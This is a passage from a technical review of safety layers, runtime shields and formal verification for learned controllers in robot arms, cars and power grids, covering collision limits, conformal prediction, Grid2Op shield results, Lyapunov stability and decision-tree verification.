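Thumm and Althoff tested this in simulation with a recording of a person walking up to the table and using a wrench. When the arm's goals were random, the policy without a safety layer had a dangerous collision in about 20% of runs. With the layer there were none, and both versions reached the goal about 65% of the time. About 10% of the runs with the layer ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee permits. Most other failures happened because the person was blocking the goal.

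In a second experiment, the person stood in the arm's most direct path. The unprotected policy never learned to get around the person, and late in training it still collided in about a quarter of runs. The protected policy learned to take a longer route. The safety layer improved task performance in this experiment because a collision ends a run before the policy can learn how to finish the task.

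### Where the premises hold for robots and cars

Thumm and Althoff assume that the safety layer knows the person's position within a fixed error, for instance from motion capture. Factory workers do not normally wear motion-capture markers. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced motion capture with two cameras and a network that predicts where 13 body joints will be. They used conformal prediction to put a sphere around each predicted joint, large enough to contain the true position 99.99% of the time in data similar to the calibration data.

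The typical sphere had less than a seventh of the volume that the 2 m/s rule gives, so the arm would have to stop less often. But the proven limit on dangerous failures was higher, at 0.95 per million hours compared with 0.16, which is just below the one per million that performance level d allows.

This limit holds under narrow conditions. The test recordings show one person, and Thumm, Frei and colleagues removed any in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s. They placed about 436 failed predictions around a simulated arm 265 billion times, so each failure appears about 600 million times. This repetition cannot reveal failures that are missing from the recordings. The simulated person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the arm's path. If the person spent ten times as long there, the limit would rise about tenfold, well above what level d allows. Thumm, Frei and colleagues also point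 out that level d requires more than a low failure rate, and that their system has no backup hardware.

The hazard is easier to state if the arm must never touch anyone while moving, but this prevents close cooperation. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a system that allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below the injury limit for that part of the body. It also checks whether the arm could trap the person, because people can withstand up to 20 times as much force when they can move away. The paper criticizes a simpler rule in the robot standard, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, because a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed.

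Kim and colleagues used the same energy limits to assess the robot arms on their motor production line. The highest contact energy was 0.295 joules, well below the limits for a person's hands, arms and torso. They left out contact with the head, which they considered unlikely because the robot arms worked below 1.2 metres. To meet the head limit as well, the robot arms would have to slow to 43% of normal speed instead of 70% when someone approached, which would reduce the contact energy by more than 60%.

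None of these limits protects the product. To protect it, a safety layer would need a model of how the parts touch and bend. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the need for explicit physical models as the main obstacle for formal methods of this kind. *X-Safe* (2026) avoids collisions between an arm and its surroundings and loses less performance than earlier methods, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies only where the surroundings barely move.

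For cars, a conservative model is harder to find. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² takes 1.25 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s covers 2.5 metres in that time. A filter that allows for this would have to slow the car whenever it passes someone on the pavement within 2.5 metres of its path. On an ordinary two-lane road, no speed would be safe if the filter also had to assume that any oncoming car might swerve. A usable filter therefore has to assume that other people mostly follow the rules, so its safety proof does not cover encounters with drivers who break them.

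A safety layer can also fail because its measurements are wrong. One that relied on the racing cars' laser would have allowed them to drive into the shiny walls that the laser missed. A second type of sensor would help, as long as it could detect the surfaces that the laser misses.

A fallback can be checked in advance or merely assumed to work. *No Free Checker* (2026) explains that in reachability-based trajectory design, every plan ends with braking to a stop, and engineers compute before the robot runs which states it can reach while following each plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three other designs built around a backup manoeuvre. When several cars influence one another, the filter must also ensure that each car still has a safe action at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated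 Vehicles* (2026) builds this property into barrier filters for connected cars. Stopping is not always safe, because a car that stops in a motorway lane to avoid an obstacle can still be hit from behind.

In *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues simulated a small robot driving among obstacles that its neural network had never seen in training. Every 0.2 seconds, a program computed the robot's reachable set, meaning the states it could reach within a given number of steps, and switched to a simple obstacle-avoidance controller if the set touched an obstacle. They assumed that this fallback controller was safe. Looking ahead 30 steps instead of 10 increased the fallback's share of the driving time from 27% to 32% and lengthened the trip from about 78 to 89 seconds. It was also too slow, since computing even 15 steps took 0.26 seconds, longer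 than the 0.2 seconds between checks.

### A runtime shield for the power grid

Power grids satisfy the first two premises fairly well, because line limits are numbers and operators measure line loads. Predicting and controlling what happens next is harder. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain that restricting a controller's actions is easy, but keeping the next state safe is hard because the grid's equations are nonlinear. They found few uses of these methods outside simulation, and most of those were in low-risk settings such as managing energy in buildings. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) describes scaling such methods to large power systems as an open challenge.

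A grid also can't be made safe by a full stop, as an arm can. Switching everything off would cause the blackout the controller is supposed to prevent, and doing nothing is safe only if the grid is already in a safe state.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. A policy proposes either to disconnect one line or to do nothing, and the shield simulates the proposal one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield rejects the proposal and the controller does nothing. In the hierarchical version, a high-level policy proposes changes to the topology, and a fixed layer below it checks them before carrying them out. Malik trained the controllers on a grid with 14 substations, then also tested them on a larger one without retraining. Runs lasted at most 200 steps,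 or just under 17 simulated hours.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line load | Actions replaced per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal conditions | Policy alone | 164 | 92% | None |
| | Policy with shield | 188 | 89% | Not given |
| Small grid, line outage | Policy alone | 50 | 121% | None |
| | Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
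| Larger grid | Policy alone | 200 | 88% | None |
| | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical without shield | 200 | 98% | None |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The shield clearly helped after an outage, when the ordinary policy lasted three times as long with it. But the results do not support Malik's claim that safety is guaranteed regardless of the policy's quality. Even with the shield, the average peak load after an outage was 14% above the limit. In normal conditions, random actions with the shield kept the grid running for only 102 steps.

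The fallback is a likely reason, because a line may already be overloaded after an outage, and rejecting the policy's proposal leaves it overloaded. The shield also simulates only one step ahead, as Malik acknowledges, so it can allow an action that causes an overload later. It simulates the current grid and doesn't check whether the grid could survive the loss of another line.

The best controller on the small grid needed its shield only once every four runs, so most of its advantage probably came from the high-level policy. An outage test of that policy without the shield would have settled the question, but Malik did not publish one. On the larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, and the ordinary policy's peak load was only one percentage point higher than the full system's. The size of this grid is also unclear, because Malik gives it 59 lines in one place and 118 buses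 in another, and connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

### Controllers that are stable by design

Some grid controllers need no runtime check to be stable, because their structure rules out instability whatever they learn. Controllers for grid frequency can be built this way. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Batteries or wind turbines can respond within seconds by supplying more power.

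Let ω be the deviation from normal frequency and u(ω) the power that the controller removes from the grid, with negative values when it adds power. After a brief disturbance, a simple model of one generator is

M dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω)

where M is the generator's inertia and D its natural damping. The function V = ½Mω² is a Lyapunov function, and it changes at a rate of

−Dω² − ω·u(ω)

If u(ω) always has the same sign as ω, V falls until the deviation is gone. A monotone controller, whose output never decreases as ω rises, meets this condition as long as u(0) = 0. For example, take the small network

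u(ω) = k₁ max(0, ω) − k₂ max(0, −ω)

and allow only values of k₁ and k₂ that are zero or positive. Reinforcement learning can then choose any of these values without affecting the proof.

The argument extends to large grids because it can treat each controller separately. If lines lose no energy, the power that leaves one end arrives at the other. Once V includes the energy stored in the lines, these exchanges cancel, leaving only the damping and one term ω·u(ω) for each controller. A grid with 10,000 controllers therefore requires checking 10,000 separate sign conditions, but no combinations of controllers. A similar argument works for voltage control in local networks where voltage responds almost linearly to the controllers' output.

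But stability is a weak requirement. A controller that never acts also satisfies the sign condition, since natural damping alone then stabilizes the frequency. The proof does not limit how far the frequency falls before it recovers, and equipment may disconnect if it falls too far. The simple model also leaves out measurement delays, which can make a controller add power when the frequency is already too high, and it does not cover overloaded lines or switching decisions.

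In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a small grid both stable and within its frequency limits. Their neural network controls the grid's wind turbines, which run alongside diesel generators. It learns to imitate precomputed solutions that keep the frequency within its limits. A constraint during training requires a Lyapunov function to fall at every step.

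The proof covers a linear model with four state variables, while the test used a detailed simulation of a grid with 33 nodes. Kamal and colleagues report that with several machines, the frequency stayed "close to" its limits. The constraint on training guarantees stability in the linear model, but whether the frequency stays within its limits still depends on how well the network imitates the solutions.

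### Policies simple enough to verify

Designers can replace the network with a policy that is easier to verify instead of adding a safety layer. A decision tree tests a series of conditions, such as whether a pole leans more than 2 degrees to the right, and each path through the tree ends in an action. A verifier can split a set of states exactly at these thresholds, so that the policy takes a single known action in each piece. In a ReLU network, the boundaries between actions can run at any angle and are much harder to trace.

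Designers can train a tree directly or make it imitate a trained network. In the second case, a proof about the tree does not apply to the network, so the tree itself has to control the system, even if it performs worse.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains trees directly, then uses failed proofs to improve them. When the verifier finds a set of states that may break the requirement, the method traces it back several steps and starts new training runs from there. The paper tests the method on the standard exercises of balancing a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, and driving a car out of a valley, which has two.

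The car had to reach the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned a policy that failed this check into one that passed. Related proofs had covered only 15% to 30% of the starting positions.

The pole was harder to prove safe. Further training raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still less than half of the 200 required. Earlier proofs for trees on this task had covered 10 steps. Several policies earned almost the highest possible reward, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for all 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27. These policies may still be safe, because the verifier over-approximates the pole's motion.

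Memory limits what the method can verify. Each threshold in a tree can split a set of states, so larger trees can produce more sets to store. The verifier discards duplicates and sets that lie inside others, but it still ran out of memory on some of the pole policies. For the car, König and colleagues also had to divide the starting positions into 16,384 intervals and check each one separately.

Decision trees work poorly on camera images because a single pixel provides very little information about a scene. A pedestrian can appear almost anywhere in an image, so the tree would need an enormous number of questions. A practical design would first use a neural network to reduce the image to a few quantities, such as the distance to the nearest person. The tree might then be easy to verify, but its safety would depend on the unverified network.
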